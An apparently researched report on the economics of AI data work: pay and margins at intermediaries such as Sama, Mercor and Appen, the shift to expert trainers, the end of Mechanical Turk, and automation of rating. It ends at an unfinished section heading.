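Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data-work intermediaries. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. But an intermediary may get 14 to 48 per cent of its revenue from a single client, so the client can threaten to leave much more easily than the intermediary can. TELUS Digital, one of the larger intermediaries, has warned investors that big clients may push for lower prices.

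Subcontracting costs workers the intermediary's margin and also weakens their position, because the company they can bargain with may not control the budget. When workers at GlobalLogic complained about their pay for helping to train Google's Gemini models, a Google spokesman told AFP that GlobalLogic was responsible for their conditions "as the employer". GlobalLogic might reply that it can pay only what Google's contract allows. Workers who haven't seen the contract can't tell which company is right.

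AI developers appear to have some influence over what data workers are paid. Anthropic told AFP that it requires rates of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, though this policy doesn't prove that every worker receives that much. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when their clients insist.

Secrecy makes it harder for workers to compare pay and contract prices. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used to develop their models. Brookings reports that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. A confidentiality agreement prevented Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia, from naming a former employer that she says owed her about $900. Workers who don't know the client, the contract price or one another's pay can't tell whether they are asking for too much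 or too little.

### The case that pay reflects local alternatives

Pay could be low even if buyers had no special power. If dozens of outsourcing firms in Nairobi competed for both clients and staff, each would have to pay enough to attract people from their next-best option, which is often badly paid informal work. If thousands of people would accept that wage, no firm would have to offer more. Competition for clients would then force the firms to pass the savings on to AI developers. On this reading, pay is low mainly because other jobs are scarce or worse, and the outsourcing firms may not make much money.

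Many workers' choices fit this explanation. A World Bank note by Nigatu and Iacob finds that most microworkers want to keep doing online tasks despite money problems and a lack of social protection. The MIT experiment at Sama also fits. But even a buyer with monopsony power has to offer something better than the alternatives, or nobody would take the work, so these findings fit both explanations.

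Stanton and Thomas provide stronger evidence that workers can get a substantial share of the gains from a job even when far more people apply than are hired. They studied a freelance platform where about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs in an average month between 2008 and 2010, and only 1,100 got one. They estimated that, compared with their next-best options, workers gained $1.97 an hour from a hire and buyers gained $2.27, so workers got about 46 per cent of the combined gain.

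Freelancers did this well partly because buyers did not see them as interchangeable. The average buyer also considered only 18 applicants before deciding, so a freelancer did not have to compete with everyone else on the site. Freelancers also proposed their own hourly rates, whereas on Mechanical Turk the buyer sets the price and the worker can only accept or decline it.

These estimates cover only people who were hired. Subtracting the value of the time spent on applications cuts workers' total gain over 30 months by more than half, from $4.52 million to $2.05 million, though buyers also had search costs. The jobs included programming, writing and office support, and hired workers billed about 71 hours on average. The data is old, but a 2023 survey of 113 freelancers on the platform gave similar results. Someone drawing boxes around cars is much easier to replace than a programmer with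 good references, so data workers' share could well be smaller.

### What evidence would separate the two explanations?

A minimum wage is one way to test whether buyers are holding pay below the value of what workers produce. If they are, a modest minimum can raise pay without reducing the amount of work, because the workers are still worth hiring. If pay already matches that value, some jobs will disappear.

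In *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, Horton (2025) randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to firms posting jobs on an online labour market. Pay rose, but somewhat fewer firms hired anyone, and hours worked fell substantially. That looks more like competition than strong monopsony power. But firms also switched to more productive workers, and Horton attributes part of the fall in hours to their finishing sooner. The least productive applicants may have lost out even if the amount of useful work done fell less than hours did. Simple labelling might respond differently, which a similar experiment could test.

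Researchers could test how much power outsourcing firms have over workers by tracking how many change firms when one raises or cuts pay and others nearby do not. The fewer workers who move, the more power the firms have. Researchers could also check whether pay in Nairobi rises when a new outsourcing firm opens there, since more competition for staff should weaken the existing firms' power.

Silva cites Fairwork research showing that workers in poorer countries face much worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client equally well or better. Differences in their work therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Buyers may be using their power to pay each group as little as it will accept, or many competing buyers may face labour markets separated by language, security rules or account restrictions. The comparison between countries does not show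 which explanation is right. If the barriers are the main cause, pay should converge when a platform opens the same project to everyone.

The most useful evidence would be the prices in contracts between AI developers and intermediaries, and a measure of how much the data improves a model. If an intermediary negotiates a higher price and its workers' pay does not change, it is keeping the gain. If its prices barely cover its costs, either the client has the bargaining power or the work is cheap to replace. Wage surveys can't distinguish these cases because they show only what the worker receives.

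## Where does the money go?

Contract prices for data work are usually secret, but leaked documents make it possible to work out the workers' share in two cases. Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home between $11 and $16 of every $100 it paid. Contractors for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, now get about $67 of every $100 those developers pay.

Both figures are shares of the fee paid for data. A worker could receive the whole fee and still get a very small part of what the developer earns from the finished model, and no stake in the company.

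### From OpenAI to a labeller in Nairobi

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with the outsourcing firm Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that OpenAI could train software to detect such text. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation that drew on payslips and internal documents.

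Most of them were ordinary labellers, at the bottom of that range. They had a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material, and could take home at most $1.44 an hour if they met every target. Only the analysts who checked their labels could reach $2. The labellers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that speed, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents per passage, and the labeller took home five to eight cents of it.

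Sama disputes these figures. It told TIME that the quota was 70 passages and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, which would be $12 to $30 of each $100. It would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of analysts and team leaders.

If Sama billed only for the labellers' hours, the share that went to workers was higher than it looks. With one analyst for every five labellers, for example, an hour of the team's work would bring in $62.50, and the six people would take home about $9 between them, or 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a labeller alone. Sama also spent money on tax and benefits for its staff, which take-home pay leaves out. Even so, on TIME's wage figures, well over half the fee would probably still be left for other purposes. It is not known how much of that was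 profit. Sama had offices to run in San Francisco and Nairobi, so it may have kept very little.

The sums were tiny for OpenAI. Sama ended the work early, and OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. If OpenAI paid the hourly rate for all the work, the workers took home about $16,000 to $24,000 in total. When TIME published its investigation, OpenAI was discussing a share sale that would value it at $29 billion. It could have doubled every worker's take-home pay for less than $25,000, so its budget does not explain the low pay. A more likely reason is that the workers lacked better alternatives.

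### From AI developers to Mercor's contractors

Mercor's gross revenue, which is what clients pay it before it pays its contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent, or $559 million, came from makers of AI models. Mercor has told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its biggest customers.

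Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a longer Chinese account of the same documents. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to about 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The pay gap between Mercor and Sama partly reflects expenses that Mercor's contractors cover themselves. They generally use their own computers and have to arrange their own insurance, whereas Sama provided an office, supervisors and some benefits. The $67 is also before tax. But these differences are too small to explain the whole gap, and Mercor's experts are also harder to replace than people who label text in Nairobi.

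Mercor expects to keep more of each $100 in future. It forecasts a gross margin of 46 per cent next year and 56 per cent in 2030, which would leave at most $54 and then $44 for contractors. Contractors' hourly pay could rise even as their share of revenue falls, because an intermediary can pay people once to make a dataset and then sell it to several clients. It can also sell software that needs fewer hours of human work for each dollar of revenue. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practise. The forecast shows where Mercor's managers hope to find profits, though a company that is raising money has reasons to make optimistic forecasts.

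Mercor pays for its own staff, offices and computing out of the $33, so not all of it is profit. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on its employees' salaries. Some of what AI developers pay Mercor therefore probably goes back to them, or to the cloud companies that run the models.

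Foody, Mercor's chief executive, also describes "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which would be about $82 each for six months. Presumably, most of the five million do little or no paid work for Mercor, and a much smaller group earns most of the money.

### Which intermediaries make a profit?

Appen, the outsourcing firm that lost its Google contract, is listed on the Australian stock exchange and has to publish its costs. Appen (2026) reports revenue of $119.9 million for the first half of 2026, in accounts that KPMG reviewed, a lighter check than an audit. For each $100 of revenue, Appen spent $45 on its crowd of freelancers, $18 on employees for particular projects and $22 on other staff. Software, depreciation and smaller items brought its costs to more than $104, so it lost money.

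| Intermediary and period | Paid to data workers, per $100 from clients | Left for other costs and profit | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's OpenAI contracts, 2021–22 | $11 to $16 after tax (Perrigo), or $12 to $30 (Sama's range) | $70 to $89 | Unknown |
| Mercor, second quarter of 2026 | About $67 before tax | About $33 | Unknown |
| Appen, first half of 2026 | $45 to freelancers, plus up to $18 to project employees | $37 to $55 | Loss of about $4 |

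Appen has been shrinking while its industry booms. Its revenue fell from $447 million in 2021 to $231 million in 2025, and a $44 million operating profit became a $19 million loss, according to Stock Analysis' *Appen Limited (ASX:APX)*. However, Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report 80 per cent revenue growth in its Chinese business. That business made $12.1 million before interest, tax and depreciation, while the business outside China lost $4.5 million on the same measure.

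Gross margins are hard to compare because sources count different costs. Appen (2026) reported a gross margin of 40.3 per cent for 2025, but the margin calculated from Stock Analysis's figures, which include more costs, is about 19 per cent. Mercor's 33 per cent may be based on a third definition.

Data work can be profitable. Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 with 110 employees and has been profitable from the start, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Scale AI had $870 million in revenue that year and more than a thousand employees, but made no profit. The employee figures exclude the freelancers who do most of the labelling. Surge is private, and without knowing what it pays its freelancers, nobody can calculate their share of its revenue. Its profits could come from a large margin on their work or from low overheads.

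Even a fast-growing intermediary can lose business quickly. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in the spring of 2026 and had not returned by July. Appen gets 68 per cent of its revenue from five customers. Dependence on a few clients helps explain why some intermediaries in the same market make large profits while others lose money.

### How much do AI developers spend on data?

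AI developers do not usually publish what they spend on data work, but the revenue of the main intermediaries gives a rough idea. Mercor's annualised revenue, monthly revenue multiplied by 12, passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Surge's revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025 (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*), and Scale AI's reached an annual rate of about $1 billion that year (Heath, 2026, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*). Appen expects up to $300 million for 2026. These figures add up to about $4.7 billion a year.

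OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). At that pace, the two would take in $108 billion in a year. The four intermediaries' revenue from all their clients equals a little over 4 per cent of that annual total.

The comparison is crude. It understates data spending by leaving out dozens of other intermediaries and the developers' own data teams, but it also counts everything that Google, Meta and other clients pay without counting those clients' revenue, which makes the spending look too large. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Even if total spending on data were twice as high, it would still be less than a tenth of the two developers' revenue. Tubaro cites a market-research estimate of a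 similar order of magnitude, $3.77 billion for the whole market in 2024, rising to $17.1 billion by 2030.

Computing costs far more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That is more than ten times the combined revenue of the four intermediaries. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. One month of that contract costs twice what Mercor received from all its clients in half a year.

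The workers' part of a developer's revenue depends on two shares:

workers' share of revenue = share of revenue spent on data × workers' share of the fee.

If a developer spends 4 per cent of its revenue on data and uses an intermediary like Mercor, workers get about $2.70 of each $100 that the developer earns. Under the terms of the Sama contracts, they would get around 50 cents. Even if intermediaries passed on the entire fee, workers would get only $4. An intermediary's margin can make a great difference to someone who earns $1.32 an hour, but it cannot explain where most of the money from AI goes.

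None of this measures how much the data contributes to a model, since even indispensable work can be cheap.

### Developers' losses and their suppliers' gains

OpenAI collects far more than its data workers do, but it spends more than it collects. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay raises spending to $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

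Part of OpenAI's loss is an investment. In 2025 the company spent about $34 billion, including $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If the research leads to products that people will pay more for, today's losses could turn into large profits. But the existing service is also expensive to provide. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin had dropped to 33 per cent, against a target of 46. At that margin, about $67 of every $100 from customers goes on providing the service, largely on running the models, before any spending on research. The company expected to use up $665 billion in cash by 2030.

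Much of this money goes to companies that supply computing. Google and Amazon, which both design their own chips, have very large deals to supply Anthropic. Amazon's is reportedly worth close to $100 billion. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry and has also invested in Mercor. These suppliers gain even if the developers never make a profit, as long as the developers can pay their bills. But not all of the suppliers' revenue is profit, because data centres cost a great deal to build, and they could stand half-empty if demand falls.

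Developers' own employees gain as well. OpenAI recorded $2.6 billion in share-based pay in one quarter, more than Mercor would collect from all its clients in a year at its June rate. OpenAI's researchers sell their expertise to an AI developer, as the people who write rubrics for Mercor do, but the researchers receive shares in the company in return.

Users benefit whenever a service is worth more to them than they pay for it. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and has cut its prices to compete with Anthropic. Investors are in effect covering part of the cost of what customers use. More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, so many of the gains go to employers rather than to people who use ChatGPT at home. Company accounts do not record these gains, but a full division of the value of AI would have to include them, and they could be larger than all the developers'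 revenue.

### Who owns the companies?

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it can be very high while the company is losing money. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when its quarterly losses were reported, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public. It closed its first day of trading on 19 November at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

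The owners of intermediaries have also become rich. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Employees could sell some of their shares as part of the deal. Mercor's contractors are not employees, and Foody did not mention any shares for them in the announcement.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's three founders became the world's youngest self-made billionaires at 22, when the company was worth $10 billion. If their wealth was nearly all in Mercor, each must have owned about a tenth of it or more. A founder who kept a tenth through the new valuation gained close to another billion dollars on paper in 13 months. If all three did, their combined gain was around seven times what Mercor paid all its contractors in the first half of 2026.

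Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, owns about 75 per cent of the company. Forbes, as reproduced by Gondola, valued his stake at $18 billion. That estimate assumes Surge is worth $24 billion, but Surge had sold no shares to outside investors to confirm that value.

Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025 is firmer evidence, because Meta actually paid. The price was $14.3 billion, according to MergerLinks (2025), or more than 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC that Meta got no voting power, according to Newsio (2025). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta, so part of the price may have been for him and for a wider commercial agreement between the companies. It would therefore be wrong to treat all $14.3 billion as the value of past labelling. Even so, Scale's owners now had shares worth billions, although the company had made no profit the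 year before, while the labellers had only their pay.

One argument for this arrangement is that shareholders take risks that workers do not. Shareholders have put about $367 million into Appen, and its accumulated losses now exceed $407 million. Appen's freelancers kept their pay when the company lost money. But data workers also take risks, such as a project ending suddenly, and they own nothing that would gain value if the project succeeded.

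### Do technology firms capture most of the value?

Tubaro argues that data workers outside AI companies "contribute to AI companies’ profits but cannot make claims on those profits". Nearly everyone who works through an intermediary does lack such a claim, but OpenAI has no profits yet for data workers to contribute to.

The claim that technology firms capture most of the value is weakest for the fees paid for data. Mercor's contractors get about two-thirds of the fee, and Appen's freelancers and project employees together get up to 63 per cent. The OpenAI contract with Sama fits the claim better, but only if much of the money that did not go to workers was profit, which is not known. It would be a mistake to apply the Sama figures to the whole industry or Mercor's figures to a labeller in Nairobi.

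The claim that AI developers capture the value is true of revenue, almost by definition, because they sell the finished product and data is a small part of their costs. It is not true of OpenAI if "capture" means keeping the money, because for now OpenAI passes on more than it earns to suppliers, employees and users. Google can gain both from developing AI and from selling computing to Anthropic.

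The claim holds best for ownership. Founders, investors and permanent employees own the AI developers and the intermediaries, and data workers almost never do. The companies' values are uncertain, and a crash could wipe out much of that value, but workers would not gain from a crash. If the companies are worth even a small fraction of their present prices, their owners will have received much more than everyone who labelled the data.

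Better figures could change some of these judgements. The most important missing figure is each developer's total spending on data work. OpenAI's reported $19 billion for research and development in 2025 does not separate data from researchers' salaries or computing. Surge's payments to its freelancers would show whether a very profitable intermediary can also pass most of the fee on to workers, and a current contract between a developer and a Kenyan outsourcing firm would show whether the 2021 terms were typical. Anthropic has to publish regular accounts now that its shares are publicly traded, but those accounts may not list data work separately.

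## Does the move to expert AI trainers change who gains, and will the work last?

In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The lowest salary at Sama in Kenya is about $238 a month. Some experts clearly gain from AI developers' new demands, but most AI trainers earn less than the lawyers' rates suggest. A trainer's work can also run out once the models have learned enough from it.

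### Why developers now want experts

Developers now want to sell models that do the work of lawyers, bankers and programmers, so they need people who can recognise mistakes in that work. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and ordinary raters could improve chatbots as long as most readers would notice the errors. But far fewer people can tell whether a legal memo cites the wrong clause, and a rater who misses the mistake may reward it.

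Cunningham reports that Sarah Gumpinger had expected more from the AI in a system she was building to give feedback to people entering professions such as law and accounting. Its feedback was vague or its standards were too low, so her company had to hire fairly senior practitioners to spell out what a good coach would tell a learner at each stage.

Some projects recreate a whole workplace. Dzieza's article on laid-off professionals describes teams at Mercor who role-play consultants or bankers. One project involved an invented mining company that was considering whether to enter the data-centre business. The team writes a hundred or more documents for such a company, and a second team then looks for requests that an AI model working with those documents will get wrong. Developers sometimes want only these requests, called "stumpers", because a model learns little from a task it can already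 do.

### What the advertisements offer

The median advertised rate was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) from AITraining.jobs, a website that gathers vacancies from the platforms. Rates vary widely between platforms, even within one profession. The table, based on *The AI Training Rate Card* from the same website, gives the highest and lowest platform medians for four fields.

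| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 5 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 4 |

Part of the gap arises because platforms hire in different countries, but it remains wide among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs, the median in law, medicine and finance combined was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category is very broad, though, and could include both surgeons and bookkeepers. In the narrower category of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, medians ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

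All these figures are offers, not earnings. "Up to $400" is a ceiling, and a successful applicant may get few hours or none. AITraining.jobs also sells interview practice to applicants, so it benefits when the work looks attractive.

Payroll data shows more modest earnings. Cunningham reports that 30.3 per cent of the AI trainers on Deel's platform earned $15 to $20 an hour and only 6.1 per cent earned $100 or more. The median was $50 an hour for American men and $30 for American women. Deel attributes the difference to specialisation, since women hold 55 per cent of the psychologist roles but only 26 per cent of the mathematician roles.

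Even at a good hourly rate, experts may not earn enough to live on. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed to pay experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. Dzieza reports Mercor's figure of around 30,000 people working in a typical week. If all three figures are right, the average expert worked about five and a half hours a week and earned about $470. That could suit a doctor with a full-time job, but not someone who relies on it to pay the rent.

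### Does pay depend on the worker's country?

Some platforms seem to set pay by country. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. A company could follow that rule and still pay an American several times as much as a Kenyan for the same task.

The trade in accounts also suggests that location matters. AlgorithmWatch found that people in India and the Philippines can buy accounts registered in Europe or the United States to earn Western pay. In other cases, the owner of a Western account hires someone abroad to do the tasks, and the two split the money.

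Many jobs are closed to people in poorer countries. Only 18 per cent of the vacancies on AITraining.jobs were open worldwide. The site's listing *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* names 16 countries where applicants may live, none of them in Africa or Asia.

Other employers advertise the same pay range in almost every country. Mercor offered $80 to $90 an hour in AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, which was open to applicants in most countries. Three hours at that rate would pay more than the lowest monthly salary at Sama. Simpler work can also pay well by Kenyan standards. AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator at micro1, $6–$10/hr* was also open to most countries, and 40 hours at $6 would pay $240. But applicants from all those countries compete for the same jobs, and neither advert guarantees those hours.

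The advertisements cannot show how often people on the same project get different pay because of where they live. Measuring that would require payslips for identical tasks from two countries, and platforms do not publish them.

### Pay cuts after hiring

Mercor cut pay from $21 an hour to $16 when it replaced its Musen project, which involved tagging Instagram videos for Meta, with one called Nova. Workers told Dzieza the job was exactly the same. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that people already on the project could continue. Whether minimum-wage law protects the workers depends on whether they are really independent contractors, which several lawsuits dispute.

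Katya, the former journalist who wrote rubrics, also took a pay cut, earning $8 an hour less on a later project than on her first. She had the same amount of time, but now had to find requests that the model failed to handle as well as write the rubrics. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

A cut in the time limit can reduce pay without changing the advertised rate. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. A worker who still needed eight hours, but recorded only three and a half for fear of dismissal, would earn 56 per cent less per hour worked. Some contractors switched off the time-tracking software and worked unpaid. The retail expert switched it off and asked chatbots for help, which the intermediaries forbid.

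These cuts result partly from how developers buy data. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry might order a batch of tasks from chemists, pause the project while it tests the effect, and then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the price the intermediary quoted may no longer cover its costs. The intermediary then has to accept less profit, pay workers less or make them work faster. Dzieza's industry sources say that intermediaries often cut pay or demand faster work.

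### Does scarcity give experts a larger share?

Experts receive a larger share of the client's fee than the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI did. Mercor's contractors get about two-thirds of what its clients pay, although Mercor expects that share to fall. Experts are harder to replace than labellers and usually have better alternatives. A lawyer with paying clients will not review memos for $2 an hour. A high rate may therefore be only what it takes to attract the lawyer, and it could still be a small share of what the work is worth to the developer.

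Many AI trainers have fewer job options than a lawyer. They include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who cannot find jobs, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Thousands of people joined Nova after the pay cut because they needed the money. People who can write clearly are much easier to find than condensed matter physicists, and expertise gives workers little bargaining power when many unemployed people have the same kind.

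Dzieza reports that only about half a dozen AI developers buy this data in bulk. Confidentiality agreements prevent AI trainers from describing their past work, so an experienced trainer may look like a beginner to the next platform. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power".

The pay gaps between platforms may also be a sign of monopsony power. If AI trainers could move freely, platforms offering $20 for legal work would lose their lawyers to those offering $141. However, the better-paying platforms may want more senior lawyers, and applying for an advertised job doesn't guarantee getting it. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

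Being scarce also gives experts less control over their work than one might expect. A specialist may decide what counts as a good answer, but the intermediary still decides how long the task should take and whether there will be more work.

### Are they training their own replacements?

Several people who train AI had lost work to it before they started. One of Dzieza's interviewees drafted episodes of a television show until the company began using ChatGPT instead. An illustrator who had lost 85 per cent of her work blamed generative AI. Their training work could not have caused these losses, because it came afterwards, but it may make the lost work less likely to return.

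The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* is based on interviews with four freelance journalists. Khaleda Khan, in Canada, corrected transcripts for xAI's chatbot Grok and traced how it had come to invent facts. The job paid better than journalism. After six months xAI did not renew her contract, and she was competing as a freelancer with the technology she had helped to improve. She said, "I didn't know it was going to happen so quickly."

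Bettina Blass helped automate her own trade more directly, by spending a year and a half writing rules for a German start-up's tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. By then she was getting fewer writing assignments, which she attributed to AI. The start-up usually paid her less than journalism did. Bisma Farooq, in India, also earned less from annotation than from reporting. By contrast, Darius Osborne, who labels data for Meta in the United States, uses his pay to support his freelance journalism.

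All four interviewees thought journalism would still need people. They know the work well, but four interviews cannot show how many journalists newsrooms will employ, and AI models have improved quickly.

Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off motoring journalist, critiques AI-written articles for Mercor. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that AI would carry on without him. He is almost certainly right, because Mercor could find another journalist. But every journalist can reason the same way, so each may gain by taking the work even if together they make their profession less secure. No survey or pay data yet shows how much this training, rather than everything else improving AI, reduces employment in the trainers' own professions.

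There is better evidence that trainers can eliminate their own training jobs. A linguist told Dzieza that he had been writing three or four rubrics a week, each built around a question the model could not answer. Late in 2025, the model began to find the right papers however obscure the theory or language, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, the project ended, and five months later he still had no work.

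### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. The service was named after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human hidden inside. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but nobody outside the company knows how many were still active.

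Amazon's only stated reason for closing Mechanical Turk was that it had decided to do so "following an assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Amazon gave workers and clients 35 days' notice. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, started using the site in 2008 and went full time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son. She said that some people still did the work more or less full time, and that insurance and travel companies were scrambling to find a replacement.

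Many of the workers were already using AI, but that doesn't show that it made them unnecessary. In 2023 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise passages from medical research. Using keystroke records and software that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. The Next Web applied the upper figure to the platform's workers in general, but the study covered a single task with few participants, and chatbots are especially good at summarising. The study did not measure how many people used AI to answer surveys or label pictures.

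Clients have little reason to pay for human judgement if they get a chatbot's answer, which they could obtain themselves for much less. But Pawloski blames the closure on Amazon investing less in the site while newer platforms attracted its workers. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) points out that Amazon also sold data labelling through another service, SageMaker Ground Truth. The closure is therefore stronger evidence of one ageing marketplace's decline than of falling demand for human data in general.

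### How models replace human raters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model takes over the annotator's job of choosing between two answers. The developer gives the model written principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and uses its choices to train a reward model. When Anthropic published its version, Constitutional AI, in 2022, the method used AI choices for harmlessness but still used people's choices for helpfulness.

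Using a model to make the comparisons can save a lot of labour. At three minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would take people 500 hours, but checking one in 20 of the model's comparisons would take them only 25. However, a model may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging, and a small human check may not catch them all.

Developers also use synthetic data, which are examples written by a model. This works best when software can check them. For instance, a model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and the developer can keep only the solutions that reach the known answer. Without such a check, models that train repeatedly on AI-written text can get worse, partly because unusual examples gradually disappear.

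Gumpinger's team ran into a version of this problem when it asked an AI to write answers with the mistakes a student would make. The results were too predictable to be useful, so the company instead hires 25 to 50 people at the right level to write samples for a single learning activity. The finished system is reportedly more accurate than human graders, so the company needs fewer people to grade, though it still needs people to write the samples.

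Developers' rules against using chatbots follow from the same concern. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs for using AI.

Automatic checks also reduce the need for graders in fields such as programming. Someone still has to design each task and its test, but the developer needs a new task or test only when the model can reliably solve the task or pass the test without solving it.

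People remain hardest to replace where the developer wants to learn about people, such as what a beginner would misunderstand or what patients find reassuring. Cunningham notes that developers also need native speakers and regional experts to check answers. Someone also has to decide what a good answer is before any model can apply the standard.

### Is total demand falling or growing?

The steep rise in Mercor's revenue suggests that spending on data work is growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and to seek Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Deel's cross-border hiring of AI trainers grew by 283 per cent in 2025, though from a very low base. PYMNTS reports that LinkedIn ranks data annotator fourth among the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

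Mercor's chief executive, Foody, argues that demand will keep growing as models improve. The United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model, and companies do those tasks in their own ways. Foody has an obvious interest in this forecast, but the reasoning is sound, if limited, because a better model can attempt more kinds of work and each new kind needs tests. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls AI training a clear example of new work that AI has created.

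The linguist's experience suggests the opposite. A field can run out of questions the model can't answer, and future models may write and check more of the tests themselves. Foody's argument holds only if developers find new fields faster than they exhaust the old ones. They are doing so now, but 800 occupations is a finite number, and a model that has learned many of them may need less help with the next.

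Spending can also rise while hours of work fall. Suppose a developer replaces 100 hours of labelling at $2 an hour with ten hours of expert work at $80. Workers' total pay rises from $200 to $800, but hours fall by 90 per cent. Revenue figures from Mercor and its rivals would not show such a fall. Detecting it would require data on hours worked by type of task and country, which the industry does not publish.

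### What this means for workers in poorer countries

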